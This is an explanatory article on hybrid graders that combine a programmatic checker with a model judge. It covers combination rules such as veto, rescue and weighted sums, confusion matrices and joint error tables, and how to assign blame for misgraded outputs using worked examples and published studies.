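# Attributing the errors of a hybrid grader to its programmatic checker, its model judge or their interaction

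## What a hybrid grader is and what counts as its mistake

A hybrid grader decides whether an AI system's output is acceptable by combining the verdicts of a programmatic checker and a model judge. The programmatic checker is code that grades an output by fixed rules, for instance by running tests, matching an answer against a reference, validating a file's structure or inspecting a database's state. The model judge is a language model that reads the output, usually alongside a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a grade. Developers use hybrid graders to measure how well a system performs and, during training, to choose which outputs to reward.

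Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains why developers want both code and model graders. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. A model can grade free text and open-ended tasks, but it costs more, its grades vary between runs, and it needs calibration against human graders. The guide recommends code where possible and a model where necessary, and many tasks need both.

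Suppose a company gives an AI agent its subscription records and asks for a short report on what share of customers cancelled in each quarter of last year and why cancellations rose in the autumn. A script can recompute the four percentages from the records and compare them with those in the report. Only a reader will notice if the report blames a price increase that took effect after the cancellations began. A model judge can do that reading, but it cannot confirm the percentages if it receives only the text of the report. *DataClawEval* (2026), a benchmark for data-engineering agents, relies on scripts for this reason. They run each output against a live database and compare the results row by row, whereas a judge working from text has no access to what the code does when it runs.

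### Expert verdict, false accept, false reject

The expert verdict is a subject expert's judgment of whether the whole output is good or bad. A grader makes a false accept when it passes an output the expert calls bad, and a false reject when it fails an output the expert calls good. Both terms apply to the hybrid's final grade and to each component's verdict.

Experts also make mistakes, and they disagree. Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, but acknowledges that experts may disagree about whether research is comprehensive. Two analysts could likewise disagree about whether the cancellation report has "explained" what happened in the autumn. Some apparent grader errors are therefore due to mistakes or vagueness in the expert verdict.

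Expert time is expensive, so researchers often use a substitute for expert labels. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a study of graders for mathematics, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the answers and checked its labels against human judgments on 1,000 examples. *DataClawEval* treats its own scripts' results as correct when it compares judges with scripts. If one of a hybrid grader's components is the reference, that component has no errors by construction, and every disagreement counts as an error by the other.

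### Who can overrule whom

Under the **veto rule**, the hybrid accepts an output only if the checker and the judge both accept it (logical AND), so a rejection by either is final. Anthropic's guide lists this as binary scoring, in which all graders must pass. Adding a judge to a checker under this rule can only shrink the set of accepted outputs, so it can create false rejects but not false accepts. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a design for the software that runs AI agents, uses no models in its standard checks. It allows a judge only when the judge is combined with those checks in a way that cannot raise the false-accept rate, a property for which it offers a theorem.

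Under the veto rule, a rejection by the checker settles the grade, so a developer can run the checker first and skip the judge whenever the checker rejects. *VReAct* (2026), an architecture for agents with built-in verification, similarly orders its stages by cost. Eleven deterministic gates check the agent's plan and seven check its answer, and the system calls a judge only where the gates cannot decide. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a test framework for agents written in Java, proposes a softer variant in which a judge's disagreement with a deterministic rejection triggers an investigation, but the rejection stands.

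Under the **rescue rule**, the hybrid accepts if either component accepts (logical OR), so each component can overturn the other's rejection but not its acceptance. Most implementations send the judge only the outputs that the checker rejected. The hybrid verifier that Huang and colleagues built for mathematics works like this, and so does the "rule-first, judge-fallback" reward in *SearchArt* (2026), a method for training search agents. *SearchArt*'s checker returns only "correct" or "inconclusive", and the judge scores the inconclusive answers. Skipping the judge on outputs that the checker accepted doesn't change the final grade, but it leaves the judge's verdicts on those outputs missing from the records.

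A **weighted sum** combines both verdicts into one number, and the output passes if that number reaches a threshold *t*. Let the checker return *c*, which is 0 or 1, and the judge a score *j* between 0 and 1. With weight *w* on the checker, the total is *wc* + (1 − *w*)*j*. The values of *w* and *t* therefore determine whether either component can overrule the other, though a developer may have chosen them for other reasons. The judge can make an output pass after the checker rejects it only if 1 − *w* is at least *t*, and can make an output fail after the checker accepts it only if *w* is below *t*.

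| Checker's weight *w* | Threshold *t* | If the checker rejects | If the checker accepts | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | always fails (total at most 0.2) | always passes (total at least 0.8) | the checker decides alone |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | always fails (total at most 0.5) | passes if *j* ≥ 0.4 | a veto rule |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | passes if *j* ≥ 0.8 | always passes (total at least 0.5) | a rescue rule |
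| 0.3 | 0.5 | passes if *j* ≥ 0.72 | passes if *j* ≥ 0.29 | the judge can overrule the checker both ways |

OpenAI's *Graders* documents a feature, which the company is now deprecating, that lets a developer write the formula directly. Its worked example takes an average, but the formula can also use a minimum or a maximum. With pass/fail grades, the minimum is the veto rule and the maximum is the rescue rule.

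In training, the grade is a reward with no threshold. The order of the answers and the distance between them matter, so one component overrules the other when it reverses that order. A component's weight may be too small to reverse it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) adds 0.1 times a model's preference, standardized within a group of 16 answers, to a reward for correctness and format. If a correct answer earns one point more than an incorrect one, the model's preferences for the two would have to differ by ten standard deviations to reverse the order, which is impossible among 16 answers. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models for coding agents, adds a model score between 0 and 1 to a base of 1 if the code change passes its tests, 0 if it fails and −0.5 if the agent never finished. A passing change therefore never ranks below a failing one, but an unfinished attempt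 with a high model score can rank above a finished attempt that failed.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, built the same kind of barrier into their system HERO on purpose, because they regard plain blending of the two signals as a source of unstable training. HERO pairs a mathematical answer checker with a reward model, which is a model that returns a bare score and no written verdict. For each problem the system samples a group of answers, and the checker divides them into accepted and rejected. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores *s* separately within each set:

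- rejected answers receive −α + 2α · (*s* − min) / (max − min)
- accepted answers receive (1 − β) + 2β · (*s* − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest scores in that set (the published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero). With α = β = 0.05, the setting for problems whose answers are easy to check, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the checker accepts two answers with raw scores of 2 and 6 and rejects two with raw scores of 8 and −1. Their rewards are 0.95, 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05, respectively. The rejected answer with a raw score of 8, the highest of the four, gets a reward 0.9 below that of the lowest-scoring accepted answer.

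For problems with harder-to-check answers, Tao and colleagues widen both settings to 0.1, which still leaves a gap of 0.8. Rewards from the two sets could overlap only if α and β together exceeded 1. HERO also multiplies the rewards for a problem by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores, but all answers to that problem share the weight, so their order stays the same. The reward model therefore only ranks answers within each set. This ranking matters most when the checker rejects every answer in a group, since identical rewards would give the training algorithm nothing to learn from. A correct answer that the checker rejects by mistake can gain at most α from a high reward model score, so it still ranks below every answer the checker accepts.

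In a **split of criteria**, the programmatic checker and the model judge assess different criteria. In Anthropic's example of a customer-service agent, code confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, while a model assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Neither component can overrule the other on a criterion, but their results must still be combined into a grade, usually by a veto or a weighted sum. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build business software, includes judge-scored items in the score for each task. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, instead assigns whole tasks to one component or the other, grading deterministic tasks by execution and open-ended analyses by a judge with a rubric.

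Finally, a developer can show the judge the checker's result and leave the judge to combine it with its own assessment. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, static analysis and agents that run the software collect evidence, and a judge model uses it to score each dimension of a rubric. If the judge's grade is final, the judge can overrule the checker's passes as well as its failures, and the checker affects the grade only through the judge. A later section discusses whether the judge weighs the evidence or merely copies it.

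Each of these designs also needs a rule for missing verdicts, and that rule can decide the grade. OpenAI's software records a 0 when a model grader returns something other than a number. *SaaSBench* drops the item from both the points earned and the points available if the judge's reply cannot be parsed, so only the remaining items count. *AgentTrustCI* proposes marking the case as unassessed and sending it for review.

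### Where a wrong grade comes from

A component may misapply a sound criterion by returning a verdict that the criterion does not support. Huang and colleagues give the example of a checker that should accept any answer equivalent to the reference but fails to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". A judge makes the same kind of error if its rubric requires the records to support every claim and it passes a report whose main claim has no support.

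A component can also apply its criterion faithfully when the criterion itself is wrong. Anthropic recounts that METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a stated score while the grading code required them to exceed it. The code ran as written and failed agents for following instructions. Shum and colleagues note that unit tests from real software projects are often too specific, or unrelated to the problem the agent had to fix. Rubrics have the same weakness. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had a model examine code changes that passed their tests but scored badly on a rubric. Some of the low scores reflected a root cause that the tests had missed, while others reflected a rubric that prescribed one particular fix.

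The combination rule can also produce a wrong grade from correct verdicts. Suppose the cancellation report gets its percentages wrong but reasons well from them. The checker looks only at the numbers and rightly rejects the report, while the judge looks only at the reasoning and rightly accepts it. A rescue rule passes the report, and so does the weighted sum in the last row of the table if the judge gives 0.9, since 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The expert calls the report bad, but improving the checker or the judge would not change the grade because both verdicts are already correct.

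This can happen because the two components apply different criteria. If both gave a plain pass or fail on the expert's own question, and both were correct, they would agree, and both the veto rule and the rescue rule would return the right grade. A component can therefore be correct by its own criterion but wrong by the expert's. For example, a checker that accepts a report with accurate numbers and bad reasoning has applied its criterion correctly, but it has produced a false accept when measured against the expert verdict on the whole report. Counts of false accepts and false rejects measure only departures from the expert verdict, so someone still has to read the case to learn whether the component malfunctioned or was designed to check only part of what the expert judged.

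Whether a grader misapplied its criterion or had the wrong one depends on what the developer wrote down. Anthropic describes a grader that penalized the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The code misapplied the criterion if the specification required agreement to two decimal places, but the criterion itself was at fault if the specification required the exact value. Where the code is the only specification, the error can't be classified until someone states what the check was for.

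### Different repairs at different costs

Repairing a checker takes engineering time because someone has to find the valid answers it rejects or turn a vague requirement into a condition that code can decide. *Bounded Loops* attributes most of the design work to the second task. Once written, the repaired check takes few resources to run. Repairing a judge also takes expert time. *Trace2Eval* collected independent human scores with written reasons and used disagreements to sharpen the judge's instructions. The judge needs to be compared with human labels again whenever its model or prompt changes. A new combination rule may take one line of code, and a developer who has stored both verdicts for every output can try it without grading anything again. But switching from veto to rescue trades false rejects for false accepts, so it is an easy repair only where the verdicts were good and the old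 rule combined them badly.

Improving the wrong part of a hybrid grader may not reduce its errors. Under the veto rule, the judge cannot overturn a rejection, so even a perfect judge would leave every false reject that the checker causes. Likewise, under the rescue rule, every false accept that the judge causes would remain even if the checker were perfect.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. A researcher then found overly rigid grading, ambiguous task descriptions and tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive set of tools around the model, the score rose to 95%. Because the grader and the tools changed together, we can't tell from the rise how much of the original shortfall the grader caused.

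## Confusion matrices for each component and the joint table they leave out

A confusion matrix compares one grader's verdicts with the expert's. It has four cells: good outputs accepted, good outputs rejected (false rejects), bad outputs accepted (false accepts) and bad outputs rejected. Developers usually make one matrix for the checker and another for the judge. These show how often each component is wrong, but not how often the hybrid will be, because that depends on whether the two components fail on the same outputs.

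### One matrix for each component

Suppose a checker, a judge and an expert each grade the same 1,000 outputs, and the expert calls 600 good and 400 bad.

| | Good, accepted | Good, rejected | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 510 | 90 | 40 | 360 | 130 |
| Judge | 540 | 60 | 80 | 320 | 140 |

The false-reject rate is the share of good outputs that a component rejects. It is 15% (90/600) for the checker and 10% for the judge. The false-accept rate is the share of bad outputs that a component accepts. It is 10% (40/400) for the checker and 20% for the judge.

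Many studies report recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of good outputs that a grader accepts, so it equals one minus the false-reject rate. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good, which is 92.7% (510/550) for the checker and 87.1% (540/620) for the judge. Precision depends on the mix of good and bad outputs as well as on the grader. If 900 of the 1,000 outputs were good and the checker's error rates stayed the same, it would accept 765 good outputs and 10 bad ones, and its precision would rise to 98.7%.

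A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a grader's errors are mostly wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a judge for agents that operate websites and found that it agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time. In the constructed example, the checker agrees with the expert on 87% of outputs and the judge on 86%, but most of the checker's errors are wrong rejections and most of the judge's are wrong acceptances.

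Xue and colleagues also report that the success rates their judge gives to agents differ from the human ones by only 3.8% on average. A gap this small can come from errors that cancel out. The judge in the example accepts 620 outputs, 20 more than the expert, because its 60 false rejects offset most of its 80 false accepts. The checker makes fewer errors but accepts 50 fewer outputs than the expert.

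### The joint error table

Suppose the developer wants to know how many errors the rescue rule would make. Under this rule, a bad output passes if either component accepts it. The checker accepts 40 bad outputs and the judge accepts 80, but the two matrices don't show how many bad outputs both accept.

Let *x* be the number of bad outputs that both components accept and *y* the number of good outputs that both reject. These are the shared errors. The totals for the two rules are then:

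- rescue rule: (40 + 80 − *x*) false accepts and *y* false rejects, or 120 − *x* + *y* errors
- veto rule: *x* false accepts and (90 + 60 − *y*) false rejects, or 150 + *x* − *y* errors

The matrices only limit *x* to between 0 and 40, and *y* to between 0 and 60. The rescue rule could therefore make anywhere from 80 to 180 errors, and the veto rule from 90 to 190, so each rule could do far better or far worse than either component alone.

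The joint error table supplies the missing numbers. It counts outputs by checker verdict, judge verdict and expert verdict together, which gives eight cells:

| | Both accept | Only the checker accepts | Only the judge accepts | Both reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 495 | 15 | 45 | 45 | 600 |
| Bad outputs | 32 | 8 | 48 | 312 | 400 |

Here *x* is 32 and *y* is 45. The rescue rule makes 133 errors (88 false accepts and 45 false rejects), and the veto rule makes 137 (32 false accepts and 105 false rejects). Both do slightly better than the judge (140) and slightly worse than the checker (130), so using the checker alone would produce the fewest errors.

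The two rules together always make as many errors as the two components together, in this case 270. This is because an output that both components get wrong is wrong under both rules, and an output that only one component gets wrong is wrong under exactly one rule. So if one rule makes fewer errors than the average of the two components, the other makes more than the average by the same amount.

Multiplying the rates in the two matrices can mislead a developer about the rescue rule, because it assumes that the judge does no worse on the outputs the checker gets wrong than on the rest. Under that assumption, the judge accepts 20% of bad outputs, so it should accept 8 of the checker's 40 false accepts. It rejects 10% of good outputs, so it should reject 9 of the checker's 90 false rejects. This calculation predicts 121 errors for the rescue rule. A developer who had only the two matrices and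 relied on that prediction would add the judge, which actually raises the total from 130 to 133.

Published figures show the same gap between component and hybrid. Huang and colleagues tested two small models of similar size as judges on DeepscaleR, a set of math problems, both alone and in a rescue rule behind the same checker:

| | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision in the hybrid | Recall in the hybrid |
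|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 99.5% | 93.5% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.0% | 95.1% | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 97.9% | 77.4% | 98.6% | 96.8% |

When used alone, the second judge misses more than four times as many good answers as the first. But in the hybrid, the two have identical recall, and the second judge's precision is a point higher. Huang and colleagues explain that small reasoning models can overthink straightforward cases. The checker handles most of those cases correctly, so under a rescue rule the judge's mistakes on them do no harm.

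### Scoring the judge on the outputs it decides

Under the rescue rule, the judge's verdict matters only for outputs the checker rejected. A conditional confusion matrix counts the judge's verdicts on those outputs alone. The example has 450 of them, 90 good and 360 bad. Under the veto rule, the judge's verdict matters only for the 550 outputs the checker accepted, of which 510 are good and 40 bad.

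| Judge's verdicts on | False-reject rate | False-accept rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 outputs | 10% (60/600) | 20% (80/400) | 87.1% (540/620) |
| the 450 the checker rejects | 50% (45/90) | 13.3% (48/360) | 48.4% (45/93) |
| the 550 the checker accepts | 2.9% (15/510) | 80% (32/40) | 93.9% (495/527) |

The judge accepts 90% of good outputs overall, but only 50% of the good outputs that the checker rejected. It accepts 20% of bad outputs overall, but 80% of the bad outputs that the checker accepted.

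The conditional figures show why neither rule helps here. Under the rescue rule, the judge accepts 93 outputs that the checker rejected. This corrects 45 false rejects but creates 48 false accepts, a net increase of three errors. If the two kinds of error count equally, a rescue rule helps only when the judge's precision on the checker's rejections is above 50%. A veto rule helps only when more than half of the outputs that the judge newly rejects are bad. Here it newly rejects 23, of which only 8 are bad, so the veto rule adds seven errors.

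Huang and colleagues tested their judges on answers that the checker had not accepted, because their hybrid uses the judge only on those. The answers were written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. One of the judges, Qwen2.5-7B, has a recall of 93.8% on all the DeepscaleR answers but only 59% on the checker's rejections, and its precision drops from 99.3% to 85%. Adding it to the checker still raises recall from 93.5% to 97.4%. Across all four problem sets, every judge they tested had a precision of at least 52% on the checker's rejections. A judge with a precision above 50% there corrects more errors than it adds, so by this measure each of them would reduce the total number of errors, some only barely.

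These conditional figures may rest on few good answers. Huang and colleagues include a baseline grader that accepts or rejects at random with equal probability. Its recall should be close to 50%, but on DeepscaleR it is 30%, a deviation typical of small counts. The published numbers for Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets for the checkers, are also slightly inconsistent. The checker's recall of 87.7% and Qwen2.5-7B's 34% on the remainder imply a hybrid recall of 91.9%, but the reported value is 90.4%. On the other three sets, the same calculation agrees with the reported recall to within 0.3 points.

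A developer who runs the judge only on the checker's rejections can still work out the rescue rule's errors. They total 133, made up of the checker's 40 false accepts, the judge's 48 additional ones and the 45 good outputs that both reject. To predict the errors of a veto rule, the developer would also have to run the judge on at least a sample of the 550 outputs that the checker accepted.

Some checkers can also abstain. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) grades agents that reverse-engineer programs, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Its rules confirm a stage of the work, deny it or abstain, and a judge decides only where the rules abstain. For example, the rules can confirm that the agent produced the right answer, but they always abstain on whether it understood the program's core algorithm. With three possible verdicts from the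 rules, the joint table has twelve cells. High accuracy on stages that the rules can settle would be weak evidence that the judge is reliable on the comprehension stages it decides.

### Error rates in published studies

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers for mathematics, which compare an answer with a reference by string matching or by parsing the formulas. Precision was above 99% in almost every case, with a low of 98.8% for one checker on Skywork-OR1. Recall ranged from 78% to 95%, and was lower on harder problem sets and for answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers can take more forms. On general science questions, the three checkers had recalls of 35%, 47% and 58%, while their precision stayed at 98% or higher.

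This study treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. On the 1,000 examples that people also labeled, GPT-4o agreed closely with them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). This supports the figures for the checkers more than the comparison of judges, because the 1,000 examples came from the whole data sets, whereas the judges' conditional scores come from the few answers that the checker rejected. Those are the harder cases, and GPT-4o may be wrong about them more often.

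GPT-4o's labels could also favor language-model judges. If a judge makes the same mistake as GPT-4o, the mistake counts as a correct verdict. The risk is greatest for the judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, since they trained it on examples of reasoning that had reached GPT-4o's verdict. Its average recall on the checker's rejections rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. Some of this gain may come from imitating GPT-4o, and some from adding the original question to the prompt.

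Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, counted errors on 500 answers to MATH-500, a set of math problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A model verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. One response it wrongly accepted ended in a long run of empty answer boxes. In the printed examples, correctness is judged against the reference answer that comes with the problem.

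Cai and colleagues report these counts as 10.4% false rejects for the checker and 33.6% false accepts for the model. Both are shares of all 500 answers, so they are lower than the false-reject and false-accept rates defined above. The model rejected 81 good answers, so at most 419 of the 500 were bad, and its false-accept rate was at least 168/419, or 40%. It also accepted 168 bad answers, so at most 332 were good, and the checker's false-reject rate was at least 52/332, or 16%.

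If both graders saw the same 500 answers, a rescue rule would make at least the model's 168 false accepts, and a veto rule would make at least the model's 81 false rejects. Either rule would therefore make more errors than the checker alone, which made 52, so this comparison doesn't require a joint table.

During training, Cai and colleagues estimate a checker's false-reject rate by treating a model's verdicts as correct. They send a random sample of the checker's rejections to a small model and count each reversal as a false reject, and they assume that everything the checker accepted is good. If the developer in the constructed example sent all 450 rejections to the judge, it would reverse 93 of them. The estimated false-reject rate would be 93/(93 + 550), or 14.5%, close to the true 15%. But only 45 of the 93 reversals are correct. The estimate is close because the bad outputs the judge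 wrongly accepts are about as numerous as the good ones it wrongly rejects. A more lenient judge would make the estimate too high.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines how grading errors affect the choice between methods for estimating a model's confidence. Human annotators labelled 141 answers to open-ended questions, judging 115 correct and 26 wrong. The exact-match checker, which accepts an answer only if it matches an entry in a list of reference answers, rejected 48 of the correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones. Paraphrases, incomplete lists and partly wrong references caused the false rejections. Zero false accepts among 26 wrong answers is still compatible with a true false-accept rate of up to about 11%.

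For a later test on the question-answering data set EVOUNA, Feng and colleagues had annotators look up the facts without seeing the reference list. EVOUNA's existing labels record only whether an answer agrees with the references, and Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect are factually correct. If they had used those labels as truth, a checker would have been counted as right for rejecting such an answer.

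Agents that carry out tasks in a web browser are harder to grade. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 attempts by four language models at tasks from five benchmarks, which six experts labeled as successful or not. A second annotator relabeled one agent's attempts on one benchmark and agreed with the original labels on 89.3% of them. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise of the twelve judges, a version of GPT-4o that saw a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

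As counts, these percentages mean that for every 100 attempts the experts call successful, the rules wrongly reject 44 of them and also wrongly accept about 11 failed ones. The GPT-4o judge wrongly rejects 17 and wrongly accepts about 36. Their error totals are nearly the same, 55 and 53, but the rules mostly reject successful attempts, while the judge mostly accepts failed ones. Whether the two together would do better than either one depends on how many errors they share, which can't be calculated from separate precision and recall figures.

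### Whether checkers reject too much and judges accept too much

In the constructed example and most of the figures above, checkers err by rejecting good outputs and judges by accepting bad ones. Developers often assume this pattern, as do Huang and colleagues, who ask a judge only about the checker's rejections because the checker's precision is high. But there are exceptions among both checkers and judges.

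The three judges that Feng and colleagues compared with their own grader on EVOUNA were too strict. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave correct answers an average score between 0.80 and 0.84, and incorrect answers between 0.03 and 0.07. The judges were given only the reference list, so they tended to reject correct answers that were missing from it, much as a checker would. On 26 such answers from earlier tests, judges with only the references averaged about 0.3, while judges that also received facts from an online search averaged between 0.65 and 0.78.

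Judges can also reject more good outputs than the checker they are supposed to correct. Cai and colleagues counted 81 such rejections by the model verifier and 52 by the checker, even though false accepts were the verifier's bigger problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the judge with the low recall on DeepscaleR, rejected 22% to 28% of good answers across the four problem sets that Huang and colleagues used, while the checker rejected 5% to 12%.

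Checkers can accept failed attempts. In the study by Lù and colleagues, experts judged that 21% of the attempts the rules accepted on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, had failed. On AssistantBench, where agents search the live web, the figure was 75%, and all but one of the judges were far more precise than the rules. AssistantBench contributed only 33 tasks, so its percentages are rough, but even on WebArena the rules were far less precise than the math checkers, which were nearly perfect on this measure.

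A checker rejects correct answers if its rules are too narrow and accepts wrong ones if its rules test only part of the task. Loosening a rule can reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. When Feng and colleagues replaced exact match with a check that the answer contains a reference answer, the number of correct answers rejected fell from 48 to 19, but the check accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers.

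### Errors that change between runs

Because a judge's grades can vary between runs, Feng and colleagues split each of its errors into two parts. The systematic part is the judge's average score for an output over many runs, minus the correct score. The fluctuation is the score in a particular run minus that average. Averaging several independent runs shrinks the fluctuation but leaves the systematic part unchanged.

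Suppose a judge accepts one good output in 70% of runs and another in 20%. The correct score for both is 1, so the systematic parts of the judge's errors are −0.3 and −0.8. With a single run, either output could pass or fail. If the developer averages many runs and accepts anything above 0.5, the first output always passes, but the second always fails even though it is good. To correct that error, the developer would have to change the judge's instructions, its model or the information it receives.

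When the three judges scored the same EVOUNA answer twice, their scores differed by 0.016 to 0.021 on average, about a tenth of their average shortfall on correct answers. In four earlier graders that Feng and colleagues ran twice, "cannot judge" was among the least repeatable verdicts, and between 79% and 89% of the answers that received it were correct. A hybrid that records a missing verdict as a rejection would therefore falsely reject most of these answers.

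The judge that returned a plain yes or no had an average difference of 0.018 between runs, or about 18 changed verdicts per 1,000 outputs. In the constructed example, only seven errors separate the checker alone, the rescue rule and the veto rule. Rerunning even a judge this stable could move enough outputs between cells of the joint table to change which of the three comes out best.

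## Blaming a component: single wrong grades, removal and repair

When an expert finds that a hybrid grader misgraded an output, the developer can check, for each component, whether the grade would have been right if that component had been right. Courts use this test, called the but-for test, to decide whether a harm would have happened but for someone's act. If the developer stored both components' verdicts, they can run the test without a new experiment by replacing one verdict with the expert's and applying the combination rule again.

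### One wrong grade

Take three more reports on customer cancellations, all graded under the rescue rule, which accepts an output if either component does.

One report has wrong percentages and a wrong explanation. The checker rejects it but the judge accepts it, so the hybrid passes it. The hybrid would have failed the report if the judge had also rejected it. The checker was already right, so the judge alone is to blame.

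Another report has the right percentages but attributes the cancellations to a price increase that came after they began. The checker accepts the report because the numbers match, and the judge accepts it after missing the date. Either acceptance is enough for the report to pass, so it fails only if the developer corrects both components.

The remaining report is good, but it gives its figures as fractions ("one customer in eight"). The checker cannot parse them, and the judge rejects the report because the judge's rubric requires a table. The report would have passed if either component had graded it correctly.

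The veto rule, which accepts a report only when both components do, reverses which of the two shared mistakes needs both components corrected. Correcting either component is enough to stop the report with the wrong explanation, because a single rejection blocks it. The report with the fractions would pass only if the developer corrected both.

The joint error table for the 1,000 constructed outputs gives the number of cases of each kind:

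| Output and verdicts | Count | Repair needed under the rescue rule | Repair needed under the veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, only the checker accepts | 8 | checker | grade already right |
| Bad, only the judge accepts | 48 | judge | grade already right |
| Bad, both accept | 32 | both | either |
| Good, only the checker accepts | 15 | grade already right | judge |
| Good, only the judge accepts | 45 | grade already right | checker |
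| Good, both reject | 45 | either | both |

Under the rescue rule, the but-for test assigns blame to exactly one component in 56 of the 133 errors. When both components accept a bad output (32 errors), it assigns blame to neither, although both verdicts are wrong. When both reject a good output (45 errors), it assigns full blame to each.

### Overdetermined errors

When both components accept a bad output under the rescue rule, the wrong grade has two causes, each sufficient on its own. Philosophers call such outcomes overdetermined, and the but-for test has trouble with all of them. If two people each pour a lethal dose of poison into the same glass, the victim would have died even if only one of them had done so, so neither counts as a cause of the death under the test.

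Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* formally defines actual causation, the causation of a particular event. Roughly, an event can count as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after a suitable change in the other circumstances. The judge's acceptance meets this condition because the grade would have depended on the judge if the checker had rejected the output. The same is true of the checker's acceptance.

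*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential accounts of causation, but mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them. Halpern and Pearl revised their definition, and Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The versions differ on whether each acceptance is a cause by itself or only the two together are. A developer does not need to settle this, because the output fails only if both verdicts change.

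Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no notion of a cause with a degree of responsibility. In their voting example, the degree for a voter on the winning side is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make that voter's vote decisive. In a 6–5 victory, each winning vote is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 victory, five other voters would have to switch first, so the degree is 1/6.

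The same formula applies to the grader. When both components accept a bad output under the rescue rule, one verdict must change before the other becomes decisive, so each component has a responsibility of 1/2. When both reject a good output, each verdict is already decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1. Across all errors, the checker's responsibility totals 8 + 16 + 45 = 69 and the judge's totals 48 + 16 + 45 = 109. The sum, 178, exceeds the 133 errors because the 45 wrongly rejected good outputs count in full for both components.

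The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group for their performance in a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted those judgments better than a simple counterfactual model did. This doesn't show that a developer who follows the same intuitions about responsibility will choose the more useful repair.

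The but-for test is also harder to apply when the judge runs only on outputs that the checker rejects. The records then contain no judge verdict for the 40 bad outputs that the checker accepted. If the checker had rejected them, the judge would still have accepted 32 of them. Philosophers call it preemption when a backup would have produced the same outcome if the actual cause had not. Attributing each error to the component that settled the grade would assign 40 false accepts to the checker, although a perfect checker would prevent only 8 of them.

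For cases like this, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone knows. Suppose the developer runs the judge on a sample of the checker's false accepts and finds that it would accept 80% of them. If we treat the missing verdicts as if the judge had given them, the checker's expected responsibility for one such error is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

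### Removal and repair

To decide which component to work on, a developer needs to count errors over many outputs. Removal, which machine-learning researchers call ablation, means running the grader without one component and counting the errors again. Repair means replacing all of a component's verdicts with the expert's and counting again.

| | Errors under the rescue rule | Errors under the veto rule |
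|---|---|---|
| Both components as they are | 133 | 137 |
| Without the judge | 130 | 130 |
| Without the checker | 140 | 140 |
| With a perfect checker | 80 | 60 |
| With a perfect judge | 40 | 90 |

Under the rescue rule, removing the judge changes the total by only three errors, so it seems almost irrelevant. Repair instead suggests that the judge is the main source of error, because a perfect judge would eliminate 93 errors and a perfect checker only 53.

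The removal figure is small because the judge's 45 corrections nearly cancel the 48 false accepts it adds. A judge that overruled the checker only three times, and was wrong each time, would produce the same figure. Dropping the checker also has offsetting effects, since it turns 15 good outputs into false rejects but removes 8 false accepts, for a net increase of seven errors.

In repair, the judge's correct verdicts don't offset its wrong ones. The 93 errors that a perfect judge would eliminate are the 48 bad outputs that only the judge accepts and the 45 good outputs that both components reject. The present judge also changes 93 grades, but the two numbers match only because it happens to accept exactly half of the 90 good outputs that the checker rejects.

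Removing the judge shows whether the present one is worth keeping. In this example it isn't, because it adds three errors and costs money to run. Repairing the judge shows how much a better one could gain. A better judge can be the most valuable improvement available even when the present one is useless.

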